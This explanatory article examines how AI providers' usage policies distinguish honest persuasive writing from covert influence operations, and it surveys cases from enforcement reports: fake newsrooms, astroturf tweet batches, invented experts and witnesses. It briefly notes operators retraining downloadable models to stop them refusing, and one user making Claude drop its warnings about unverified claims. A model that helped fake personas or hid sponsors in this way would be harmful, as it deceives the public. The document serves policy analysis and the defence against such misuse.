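# How AI assistant policies separate legitimate persuasive writing from deceptive influence operations

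## What is the difference between persuasive writing and an influence operation?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write speeches, opinion articles, campaign posts and letters to legislators on request. Most people would call this advocacy content, which is writing meant to move readers towards a position, candidate, policy or product. Some users want the same kind of text for an influence operation, which is an organised effort to sway opinion that hides or falsifies who is speaking, who is paying or how many people agree. Providers, the companies that offer AI models, want to help advocates and stop influence operations, but this is difficult because an advocate and someone running an influence operation can ask for exactly the same text.

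### Advocacy and hired writers

Persuasion is a normal part of public life. In *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?*, Yadav, Riedl and colleagues (2023) mention a billboard for a fast-food chain, a campaign video on YouTube and a government's polio vaccination drive. Op-eds (signed newspaper opinion articles by outside contributors) and lobbying letters are also persuasion, and nobody expects them to be balanced. An op-ed in favour of a tax cut leaves out most of the case against it, and readers can allow for that because they can see who signed it.

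People who want to persuade have also long paid others to write for them. Politicians employ speechwriters, and companies hire public relations firms. A message's sponsor is the person or body that pays for, commissions or directs it. When a minister reads out a speechwriter's text, the audience knows who the sponsor is, though it may not know who drafted the text.

An assistant that drafts a speech is in much the same position as a speechwriter. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, classes a persuasive essay written on request as a "performative assertion". The user and the model both understand that the essay does not express the model's own view, so the model is not lying when it writes one. Anthropic says this settles only whether the model is being honest, and it treats whether Claude should help a user who means to deceive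 somebody else as a question of harm.

Hired persuasion with a hidden sponsor is also much older than AI. Yadav and colleagues describe how the US military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to print stories that American troops had written, and how the British firm Bell Pottinger ran a covert campaign in Iraq under a $540 million contract, producing television segments that looked like they came from Arabic-language news networks. These campaigns took staff and a great deal of money. Language models make the labour cheaper. In several cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), operators with few resources used Claude to work at a far larger scale than they could have managed alone.

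### Concealment in the definitions

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an August report on accounts the company had banned, defines covert influence operations as deceptive efforts to sway public opinion or politics by actors who do not reveal their "true identity or intentions". Anthropic's definition, from September, covers efforts to manipulate public discourse with the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". Anthropic gives the example of a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and all push one political view over a week. The citizens do not exist, and the accounts do not show who is behind them.

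Both definitions emphasize concealment, but only OpenAI's requires it. Anthropic's includes the word "typically", so it could also cover an operation that is open about its source but deceives in some other way, such as a state broadcaster that airs fabricated stories under its own name.

OpenAI's phrase "or intentions" is also broader than it looks. Few advocates list all their motives, and a company that says it opposes a tax to protect jobs may care mainly about its profits. Taken literally, the phrase would cover much ordinary lobbying, which only the word "deceptive" excludes. A hidden identity is easier to establish than a hidden intention, which is one reason for a rule to focus mainly on hidden sponsors.

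Researchers do not all use the term in this narrow sense. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 workshop paper, does: it reserves the term for efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity. For Yadav and colleagues, by contrast, the term covers any organised attempt to move an audience or a result in a chosen direction, and advertisers, activists and celebrities all run influence operations. They then ask which of these are acceptable in a democracy, and propose three tests:

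- whether the audience can see where the campaign comes from
- whether the information is of good quality, which includes being accurate and complete
- whether the campaign asks people to do something peaceable.

A campaign has to pass all three tests, so it fails if its information is false or its source is hidden, even if it does well on the other tests. The providers' usage differs from this partly in vocabulary, but the three tests have the advantage of treating falsehood and concealment as separate faults.

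### Actors, behaviour and content

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019), a framework from disinformation research, makes the same separation more generally. It sorts the problems with a deceptive campaign into three categories.

Manipulative *actors* knowingly run campaigns designed to hide who they are and what they want. Deceptive *behaviour* covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Harmful *content* is the message itself, such as a false cure or a doctored video. François observed in 2019 that the American public worried mostly about actors, technology companies about behaviour, and governments about content. She explains that governments focus on content because it is the most visible of the three. Anyone can read and judge a post, but outsiders can rarely tell who runs an account or which other accounts it is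 coordinated with.

One of her examples shows that the three can come to light at very different times. In September 2014, a set of apparently unconnected Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the story as a hoax, which is a finding about content. It became clear only later that the accounts were working together to create the impression of a local panic. The platforms and the US government took a few more years to name the actor, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in Saint Petersburg that ran fake accounts.

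Several common terms belong under behaviour, although each also involves a false or hidden actor. A sockpuppet is an account run under an invented identity. Astroturfing makes an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term from Facebook's rules, means accounts working together while misleading others about who runs them or whether they are linked. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it was acting "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". François notes that later analysis found hate speech and manipulated images in the material, but Facebook did not need that finding to act.

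The criteria people propose for AI assistants fit into this scheme. Viewpoint and truthfulness both fall under content. A viewpoint rule depends on which side a text takes. Its opposite is viewpoint neutrality, which means applying the same rule to a request whichever side it argues for. A truthfulness rule depends on whether the claims are correct. Sponsor disclosure, which means telling the audience who the sponsor is, falls under actor.

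Rules about actors take two forms, which are easily confused. A company can exclude particular actors, as Twitter did in August 2019 when it stopped state-controlled media from buying advertisements but let them keep their ordinary accounts. Or it can allow everyone but require them not to hide who they are. Sponsor disclosure rules are of this second kind, so a foreign government that signs its own op-ed complies with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) made a somewhat similar argument, that in some cases manipulative techniques are a better guide to illegitimacy than whether the actor is foreign or domestic.

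Requiring sponsor disclosure still allows anonymous speech. A dissident who writes under a pen name, for example, has no hidden sponsor to disclose. François stresses that anonymous and pseudonymous speech protects vulnerable people who could not otherwise take part, and that banning it would do little to stop well-funded operators.

AI disclosure, a separate matter, means telling the audience that a machine wrote the text or is speaking. California's "Bot Law", which François quotes, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but users who disclose that it is a bot are not liable. An account could comply by labelling itself a bot without telling readers who was paying for it.

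The Carnegie Endowment (2020) set out a longer version of the framework, ABCDE, which adds degree and effect. The Breakout Scale is the usual measure of how far an operation has spread. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) proposed it as a way to compare operations using observable data. Of its six categories, Category One covers content that stays in one community on one platform, and the higher categories cover operations that spread across platforms, reach the mainstream media, or provoke a policy response or a call to violence. The 2026 workshop paper objects that the scale suits operations that seek a mass audience but has shown its limits with those that do not. Because the scale measures spread and not deceit, an investigator can use it to judge how serious an operation is, but not whether a piece of writing belongs to one.

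### One argument in four versions

An invented example helps to show what each criterion would do. Suppose that a government proposes a cap on electricity prices, and an electric utility opposes it. The utility argues that a cap would leave it too little money to maintain its lines, so that power cuts would become more common. It asks an AI assistant to help make the case, and the argument reaches the public in one of four forms:

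- **Version A.** The utility publishes an op-ed under its own name. Every factual claim in it is true.
- **Version B.** The utility signs the same op-ed but adds an invented figure: power cuts doubled in a neighbouring region after a cap came in.
- **Version C.** A professor of energy economics signs the op-ed, and every factual claim is true. The utility is secretly paying the professor.
- **Version D.** Fifty short posts appear online under the names of fifty local residents. The facts about the price cap are true, but the utility invented the residents.

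| Version | Does viewpoint catch it? | Does truthfulness catch it? | Does sponsor disclosure catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true op-ed, signed by the utility | No | No | No |
| B: signed op-ed with an invented figure | No | Yes | No |
| C: true op-ed by a secretly paid professor | No | No | Yes |
| D: fifty true posts by invented residents | No | No | Yes |

All four versions oppose the cap, so viewpoint does not distinguish them. A provider that disliked the position could refuse all four, but it would then be refusing the honest op-ed along with the text attributed to fake residents.

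A truthfulness rule that applies only to claims about the price cap rules out only the invented figure. Each post in version D also falsely implies that a resident wrote it, but that falsehood is about the speaker, and a truthfulness rule extended to cover it becomes a rule about identity. Version C is a clearer test because the professor is real and may believe every word of the article. The only fact readers lack is that the utility is paying, which they would probably want to know before deciding how much the professor's opinion should count.

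Requiring sponsor disclosure catches both C and D but misses the invented figure. A rule aimed only at deceptive behaviour would do less, because it would catch the fifty residents but miss the professor, who has a single byline and no fake accounts.

Some providers also restrict scaled messaging and targeting. Scaled messaging means producing or sending advocacy in bulk, often by automation. Targeting means shaping a message for particular people or groups, or directing it to them, based on their traits. Neither requires concealment. For example, the utility could send every customer a signed letter showing the cap's effect on that customer's bill.

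### Where a provider can enforce the line

Having chosen a criterion, a provider can apply it in the model's replies, in the terms that customers accept, and in investigations of accounts.

The model's replies are governed by a behaviour document, which is a provider's published statement of how the model should respond. The main examples are Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which was revised in August 2026 according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Providers train their models to follow these documents, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concedes that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what will happen to the text afterwards. Anthropic accepts that Claude typically cannot verify what users tell it about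 themselves, and says that Claude need not act as the last line of defence.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for anyone who submits inputs to its products, from a person using the Claude app to the end users of another company's software built on Claude. Because the rules apply to people, they can cover what users do outside the conversation. For example, the policy forbids users to conceal the sponsorship of content meant to influence public opinion. Anthropic must detect a suspected violation before it can issue a warning or slow, limit, suspend or end access.

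That is the job of investigators, who can compare many conversations and accounts and check them against outside evidence. Anthropic notes that a social media company usually sees an operation once the posts are circulating, whereas an AI provider may see it while someone is still planning the campaign and drafting the material. The provider can't directly see what happens after publication, so Anthropic relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting for that stage.

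The four versions look different when viewed from each of these three positions. In version B, the model may question the figure, but the utility can also add it after the chat ends. In version D, one account may ask for fifty posts in the voices of fifty residents, which is a strong signal even within a single conversation. If the utility spreads the work over several accounts, only an investigator is likely to connect them. Version C is the hardest to detect. The professor asks for an op-ed against the price cap and supplies accurate figures, as an unpaid professor would, so the model has no reason to refuse. The usage policy forbids the arrangement, but the proof may be a bank transfer that the provider never sees.

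## What do providers' rules allow and forbid?

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to invent supporters, but they treat open advocacy differently. Anthropic lets customers argue for a candidate or a policy as long as they are honest about the facts and who is speaking. OpenAI's usage policy bans political campaigning and lobbying, but its guidance permits a fair amount of campaign work.

### Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns

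Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and contains a new section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". Anthropic explained in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already prohibited this, but its rules were spread across four sections, on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section combines them and covers both commercial and political deception, so it treats a fake hotel review much like a fake letter from a voter.

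Under this section, users may not:

- run fake people, accounts, media outlets or organisations, or impersonate real ones, to mislead others about who is speaking, how many people hold a view, or whether they are dealing with a human
- misrepresent or intentionally conceal who sponsors content meant to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers
- spread content through outlets, websites or accounts that only look independent, to hide that it has a single source
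- plant content of disguised origin where search engines and AI systems look for answers
- build or maintain tools for deceptive campaigns
- sell any of this as a service, or raise money for it.

Of these rules, only the sponsorship rule applies to version C, the op-ed by the secretly paid professor. It also covers messages to officials, so it would apply if the professor sent the same arguments to the energy regulator without disclosing the payment.

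The rule on search engines and AI systems deals with a newer technique. Suppose the utility sets up ten websites that look like independent energy institutes and uses each one to claim that price caps cause power cuts. Even if few people visit the sites, a chatbot that searches the web for price caps could find ten sources that seem to agree and pass the claim on to people who never see them.

The rules on tools and sales extend to people who write no propaganda. A programmer who uses Claude to build software for managing sockpuppets breaks the policy, and so does a firm that uses it to write a brochure for its astroturfing service. Neither the software nor the brochure has to contain a political opinion or a false statement, so a rule based on viewpoint or truth would not cover them. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the same approach to agents, which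 are models that carry out tasks on their own using software and websites. Users may not have an agent automate an influence operation, manipulate an online poll or produce artificial likes and comments.

Separate rules elsewhere in Anthropic's policy forbid users from spreading "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including about policies. The invented figure in version B therefore breaks the rules even though the utility signs the op-ed. Under Anthropic's rules, as under Yadav and colleagues' three tests, either falsehood or concealment is enough for a text to fail.

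The duty to disclose AI use is narrower. A chatbot that deals with the public must tell people that it is an AI, and nobody may send voters or officials mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. An op-ed that Claude drafts and a person signs generally needs no label unless the newspaper requires one, because the policy also forbids submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". Otherwise, the utility in version A can sign its article without saying how it produced the text.

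### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic initially barred businesses from using its models for political advocacy or lobbying, or for targeted campaigns to influence elections and referendums. The rule, set out in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), did not apply to individuals, but the policy barred everyone from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, disinformation campaigns and deceptive comments or reviews. Anthropic explained in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) that it was taking a cautious approach to politics because generative AI was still relatively new.

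In June 2024 the company applied the ban to all users. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) described the change as a clarification of definitions, but the new text was much broader than the old one. Users were not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". On a literal reading, Anthropic would not have let the utility write version A, or let a pensioner write to a local paper in favour of a bus lane. The rule was neutral between viewpoints because it barred advocacy for any of them. It also made sponsor disclosure almost irrelevant to political writing, because an advocate who signed an article broke the rules just as a covert one did.

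Anthropic dropped this blanket ban in August 2025. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users had said the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy, in force from September, allowed honest advocacy but barred political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved voter and campaign targeting. For example, it prohibited political movements that misrepresented their source or scale, and lobbying material with demonstrably false claims. By 2026 Anthropic was using "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request in its election tests.

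| In force from | Open political advocacy | Voter targeting | Hidden or false source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Banned for businesses | Banned for businesses | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour banned |
| June 2024 | Banned for everyone | Banned as part of campaigning | Fake personas that mislead about origin banned |
| September 2025 | Allowed | Banned if based on individual profiles or data | Fake personas and artificial political movements banned |
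| November 2026 | Allowed | No separate ban | Fake personas, hidden sponsors, disguised outlets and seeded sources banned |

Anthropic's 2025 policy forbade "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo (2026) compared it with the 2026 policy in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, and found no such rule in the newer text. Anthropic described most of its 2026 edits as clarifications, but dropping this rule changes what customers may do.

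The current policy still limits how a campaign gathers its data. The surveillance section forbids targeting people by monitoring their online activities without consent, which could apply to a campaign that profiles voters from their browsing. Another rule restricts building profiles of individuals for third parties, but only where the profiles serve some other use that Anthropic prohibits. A party that sends a signed, accurate and personalised letter to each person on its own list of supporters does not seem to break any of these rules, though it would have broken those in the 2025 text.

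The 2026 version is also the first to explicitly prohibit hiding a sponsor. The 2025 rules on misinformation and elections came closest, with a clause on political movements that misrepresent their source, but a single op-ed by a paid professor would be hard to call a movement. The older rules on false attribution didn't cover version C either, because they applied to fake personas and impersonation "without consent or legal right", and the professor agrees to everything. The current policy drops that phrase, and its sponsorship rule applies whether or not the person who signs has consented.

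Rules on AI disclosure have mostly loosened, while those on sponsors have grown stricter. The 2023 and 2024 texts prohibited presenting the model's output "as human-generated", which, read literally, ruled out ordinary ghostwriting. The 2024 policy also required human review and AI disclosure when customers published automatically generated media content. Rijo notes that this requirement remained in the 2025 text but has since been removed. A local news site can therefore publish automated articles without an AI label, as long as it does not misrepresent what it is. The change seems sensible for op-eds and speeches, because knowing the sponsor is usually more useful to readers than knowing the drafting tool. It is harder to defend for automated news, where human review also catches errors.

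Rijo also noticed that the 2026 policy lets Anthropic act if it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 policy let it act if it learned of one. The new text also adds warnings and limits to the list of penalties. The lower threshold matters most for hidden sponsors, because Anthropic will seldom see the payment that would prove a violation. But it also makes it easier to penalise honest customers by mistake. In early 2024 Anthropic said that its suspensions came with careful human review to prevent false positives, but the current policy doesn't include that assurance.

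### OpenAI's ban on campaigning and lobbying

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter on this subject. One line bars "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Another bars political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization activities", meaning efforts to discourage people from voting. Neither line mentions sponsors, so the ban on campaigning and lobbying applies whether or not the user discloses who is behind the message.

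OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already contained the same line on campaigning and lobbying, and the company's notes on the latest revision mention model training, child safety and national security but not politics. Its rules on bulk content date back to at least February 2021, when it clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. OpenAI reviewed customers' applications at the time, but in November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register and began relying on automated and manual monitoring.

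OpenAI later came to rely more on its usage policy, so the wording of its ban on political campaigning and lobbying matters a good deal. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would stop testing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. It would instead address that risk by restricting these uses in its terms of service and monitoring for violations.

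OpenAI's formal policy bans any use of its products for political campaigning, but its statement on the elections prohibited only "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and suggested that campaigns could use its products in other ways. Bernard (2026) pointed out this mismatch in June in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's October update to the statement, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), kept the ban on scaled messaging and again allowed campaigns to do "responsible, human-directed work", including everyday writing and translation.

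OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* deals with the conflict by defining campaigning narrowly, as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale. A candidate may therefore use ChatGPT to draft a speech they will deliver, but not a batch of campaign emails. The page also bans fake endorsements, fake voter letters and other astroturfing. OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic gave a similar reason in early 2024 for a ban it has since withdrawn.

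The help page settles most of the conflict that Bernard found, but a customer who reads only the policy would conclude that the speech was forbidden. The page also doesn't explain what counts as lobbying. The utility's signed op-ed in version A is not campaigning in OpenAI's sense, because it concerns a price cap proposed by the government, not a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. It might still be lobbying, since the utility wants to stop the government from adopting the cap. If lobbying means only direct contact with officials, the op-ed is allowed but a letter making the same points to the energy minister is not. If it means any organised attempt to change policy, both are forbidden, and so is much of the ordinary work of charities and trade unions.

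OpenAI addresses version C less directly than Anthropic does. Hiding the professor's payment could count as deceit, but a customer has to infer that. OpenAI says in its election statement that its policies prohibit "deception about the origin of AI-generated content", which might cover hiding a sponsor or only hiding that a machine wrote the text. Version D is easier to classify, because inventing fifty residents to oppose a policy is deceit on any ordinary reading.

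A ban on campaigning is easier to enforce than a ban on hidden sponsors, because an investigator can often recognize a campaign email from its text alone, while identifying a sponsor usually depends on facts outside the conversation. But a ban on campaigning also stops people who have nothing to hide, which led Anthropic to change its policy.

Both companies can make exceptions. OpenAI may approve otherwise prohibited uses for specific partners, case by case. Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adjust its restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's policy does not list any restrictions that these contracts must keep, so it is unclear whether one could lift the ban on concealed sponsorship. This matters because governments have concealed their sponsorship before, as when the US military secretly paid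 Iraqi newspapers to run its stories.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral

Bernard's analysis is also a useful guide to the other large providers, though it focuses on the US midterm elections and includes no Chinese company. In the table below, "not established" means the analysis does not show whether a company has such a rule, and the company may well have one.

| Provider | Viewpoint | Falsehood | Hidden sponsor | Fake persona | Scale or targeting |
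|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any side allowed | False or misleading political information banned | Banned | Banned if meant to mislead | Mass automated messages to voters or officials banned if they hide their artificial origin |
| OpenAI | No side singled out, but campaigning and lobbying banned | "Deceit" banned | Not named, but "deceit" may cover it | Impersonation and astroturfing banned | Scaled or individually targeted campaign messages banned |
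| Google | Not established | Rules for search, advertising and YouTube; not established for Gemini | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Not established | Llama's terms ban disinformation | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
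| Mistral | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google and Meta also own major platforms where people publish political material. Google's election page, as Bernard describes it, refers to its policies against deception in search and advertising and to YouTube's rules on election misinformation. It does not set out specific rules against making deceptive content with Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Meta's election statement covers AI labels in advertisements and the company's work against deceptive influence campaigns, but does not describe safeguards for its own AI products.

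Platform rules can help, but they do not cover text that someone writes with Gemini and publishes on a site Google does not own. Customers also need to know what the assistant's own terms permit, which they cannot learn from a rule about YouTube videos.

Microsoft made commitments before the 2024 elections, especially on political deepfakes, but Bernard found no updated information from the company for 2026. The French developer Mistral, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the social media company Snap all have policies specifically on elections and some relevant safeguards. The AI search company Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, so it, like OpenAI, bans the activity itself.

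xAI has no clear election policies, Bernard writes, and its models will endorse candidates. An endorsement by the model raises a different problem from advocacy on a user's behalf. A person who asks for a speech supporting a candidate has already chosen a side, whereas a person who asks an assistant how to vote may take its endorsement as advice.

### Terms the policies leave undefined

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines the words that decide the hard cases, of which "misleading" is the most troublesome. Suppose every sentence in version A is true, but the utility leaves out a second region where power cuts became rarer after a price cap. Some readers would call that misleading. The rule would cover most op-eds if it included selective evidence, but limiting it to false statements would let an advocate give a false impression with carefully chosen true ones. Anthropic presumably does not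 object to one-sidedness alone, because it treats campaign content as legitimate.

The policies also leave unclear how much intent matters. Anthropic has changed "misinformation" to "disinformation" in the title of its section on false information. People generally use "disinformation" only for deliberate falsehoods, while "misinformation" also covers honest mistakes. But Anthropic's current rule on political information does not require intent, so a campaigner who repeats a wrong statistic in good faith could technically break it. OpenAI's word "deceit" suggests a deliberate act, though the company does not say so.

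Anthropic does not say whether sponsorship requires payment, or whether directing the work is enough. A fee for a particular article clearly counts. It is less clear whether a large annual grant from the utility to the professor's department counts if the utility never mentions the op-ed, or whether owning shares in the company does. Anthropic also does not say where a disclosure must appear. A line under the headline and a sentence on the professor's university web page would both reveal the grant, but few readers would see the web page.

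The rule applies to people who "misrepresent or intentionally conceal" a sponsor, so whether silence breaks it depends on whether the silence is intentional. A professor who forgets to mention a small grant has not intentionally concealed it, but one who agrees with the utility to keep quiet has. Many cases will be less clear, and the provider would have to judge a person's reasons from a few requests for help with an article.

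It is unclear whether the rule against fake personas that mislead people about the origin of content covers a dissident who writes under a pen name. Anthropic exempts parody, satire and fiction that the author clearly labels, but does not mention pseudonyms. The sensible reading is that pen names are allowed, because they hide the writer's name without creating a false impression that the writer is independent or that many people share the view. On that reading, it is harder to defend a dissident who invents a biography to win readers' trust, even for self-protection.

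Providers have some reason to leave such terms loose. A precise definition would show operators how to stay just within the rules, and no list can anticipate every scheme. But vague rules deter honest users more than dishonest ones. A charity with a reputation to protect may give up on a permitted campaign because it can't tell whether the policy allows it, while someone posting as fifty invented residents won't check the policy at all. Worked examples would help, and OpenAI's help page already has them for campaigning. Anthropic could add some for sponsorship, such as the grant, the shares and the pen name.

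### Licences for downloadable models

Usage policies work best when customers use a model through the provider's own service, because the provider can monitor use and close accounts. Some companies also release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so people can run it on their own computers. The developer can set terms for these users in a licence, but it can't enforce them by closing an account.

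The acceptable use policy for Meta's Llama models, for example, prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation", as Bernard notes. By itself, that clause addresses falsehood and would not obviously apply to version C. A licence could use Anthropic's wording on sponsors instead, but the developer would still have no direct way to see who was breaking it. Someone running an influence operation on a private computer does not send Meta the requests or the results, and can retrain the model to stop it from refusing.

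A licence can still matter to people who operate openly and could be hurt by legal action. If a public relations firm sells a service built on a downloadable model, or a hosting company runs the model for paying customers, the developer can identify the company and threaten legal action when it breaks the terms. The developer could also require hosts to monitor for deceptive campaigns, which would restore some of the oversight it lost when it released the weights. Neither measure would stop an anonymous operator with a private copy.

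Providers that keep their weights private try to avoid losing control in this way. OpenAI requires companies to get approval before giving others direct access to its models, and Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale and using new accounts to get around a ban. These rules help providers keep track of who uses their models, but an operator who loses an account can still switch to a downloadable model. A usage policy can therefore make one company's model harder to misuse without stopping an influence operation.

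## What have enforcement reports found?

When providers ban the people behind an influence operation, they sometimes publish an enforcement report, which describes who the users seem to have been, what they asked the model for and where the text ended up. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence cases from enforcement between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI has published such reports since February 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks by October 2025, including hackers and scammers.

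All nine of Anthropic's cases came before its November 2026 policy, so the explicit ban on hidden sponsors did not yet apply to them.

### Influence for hire

Of the publishers whose output is known, LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, published the most. An account that Anthropic traced to the agency used Claude to write for about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of made-up journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and spread them.

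Anthropic concluded that LKM supported whichever side was paying at the time. LKM sometimes had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite slants for different audiences. The sites ran 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically took the government's side on mineral deals and on its tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The invented newsrooms and reporters were a violation regardless of who paid for them.

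A Kenyan case closely resembles version D, the fifty posts by invented residents, even in its subject. One operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity tariffs. Others claimed the opposition coalition was breaking up ahead of the 2027 election. Anthropic considers it plausible that the operator was aligned with the ruling coalition, but it has not identified an organisation behind the tweets.

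The same operator also used the template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. One promotion became a series of supposedly personal tweets with a link in every fifth post. A ban on political campaigning would cover the tweets about tariffs but not the ones about shopping, although both misled readers in the same way. The case supports Anthropic's later decision to put commercial and political deception under one set of rules.

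Anthropic also linked BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, to a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which the company sold as a service. The platform had about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site, and census and voter data covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its operators produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

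### Invented news, witnesses and experts

An operator in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts from Claude at a time. Using 29 Claude accounts, the operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. These promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and portrayed its rivals as foreign agents. The operator aimed the finished videos at rural supporters with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

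Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this. If the operator was working alone, there was no sponsor to disclose. The violation was fabricating the stories, which would still have been false with a name at the start of each video.

A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, depended on hiding its source. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to government officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. It also set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and used this front to publish human-rights reports that the state had written. The operator had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, as if they were independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Neither speech mentioned the UAE, because the operator had told Claude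 to leave it out.

The testimony resembles version C, the op-ed by the secretly paid professor, because an interested party supplied the words for someone else to present as their own. Anthropic does not say whether the two people knew where their texts came from.

OpenAI's August 2026 case involved false experts. The company banned accounts in Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The institute's website claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. OpenAI sampled 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site attributed one article on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

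Much of the copied work was real scholarship, and it made the institute look respectable. The site also published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, along with hostile reports on Western countries. ChatGPT wrote none of the articles that OpenAI examined. The operators mainly used it to write social media posts advertising them, so a check on the accuracy of ChatGPT's own output could easily have missed the operation. OpenAI could not determine the relationship between the Russian operators, the institute and a few real people who seem to have represented it in Israel.

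OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a smaller case of the same kind. One ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, wrote long opinion articles about African politics. Many of them appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library. His supposed photograph matched an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI named the operation "No Bell", after an article recommending Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize.

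Most of the articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain or the United States. Newspapers print similar opinions from real people, and fact-checkers can do little to verify an opinion, such as the claim that somebody deserves a prize. But editors and readers were wrong about who was making the argument.

### "Data Center Bandwagon"

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes an operation whose central claim was largely accurate. The people behind it probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted these on X, with links to genuine news stories about the power grid.

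OpenAI wrote that the accounts were "claiming" that data centres pushed up prices. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* objected to the wording, because Bloomberg had found price rises of up to 267% in areas near data centres. Those figures do not prove that data centres caused the whole increase. Many real Americans were making the same argument in good faith, and one of them could have asked ChatGPT for the same comic strip and posted it without deceiving anybody.

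The invented Americans and the hidden client made the campaign an influence operation. Separately, OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China or Russia, so the campaign's users in China and the Burke Institute's promoters in Russia would have broken its rules even if they had signed their posts honestly.

### Russian state media

Sputnik and RT are harder to classify because the Russian state openly owns or funds them. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users were producing material for several Sputnik services, the news agency RIA Novosti, and RT's English-language newsroom.

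Two of the users did things that would break any news organisation's rules. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova amplified fabricated claims about the country's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets then ran the same story, so each seemed to confirm the others. A contractor who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish-language service also supplied material to a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. Elsewhere, Anthropic's report describes a user in a state-media operation who told Claude to remove its warnings that certain claims were unverified and to present everything as confirmed.

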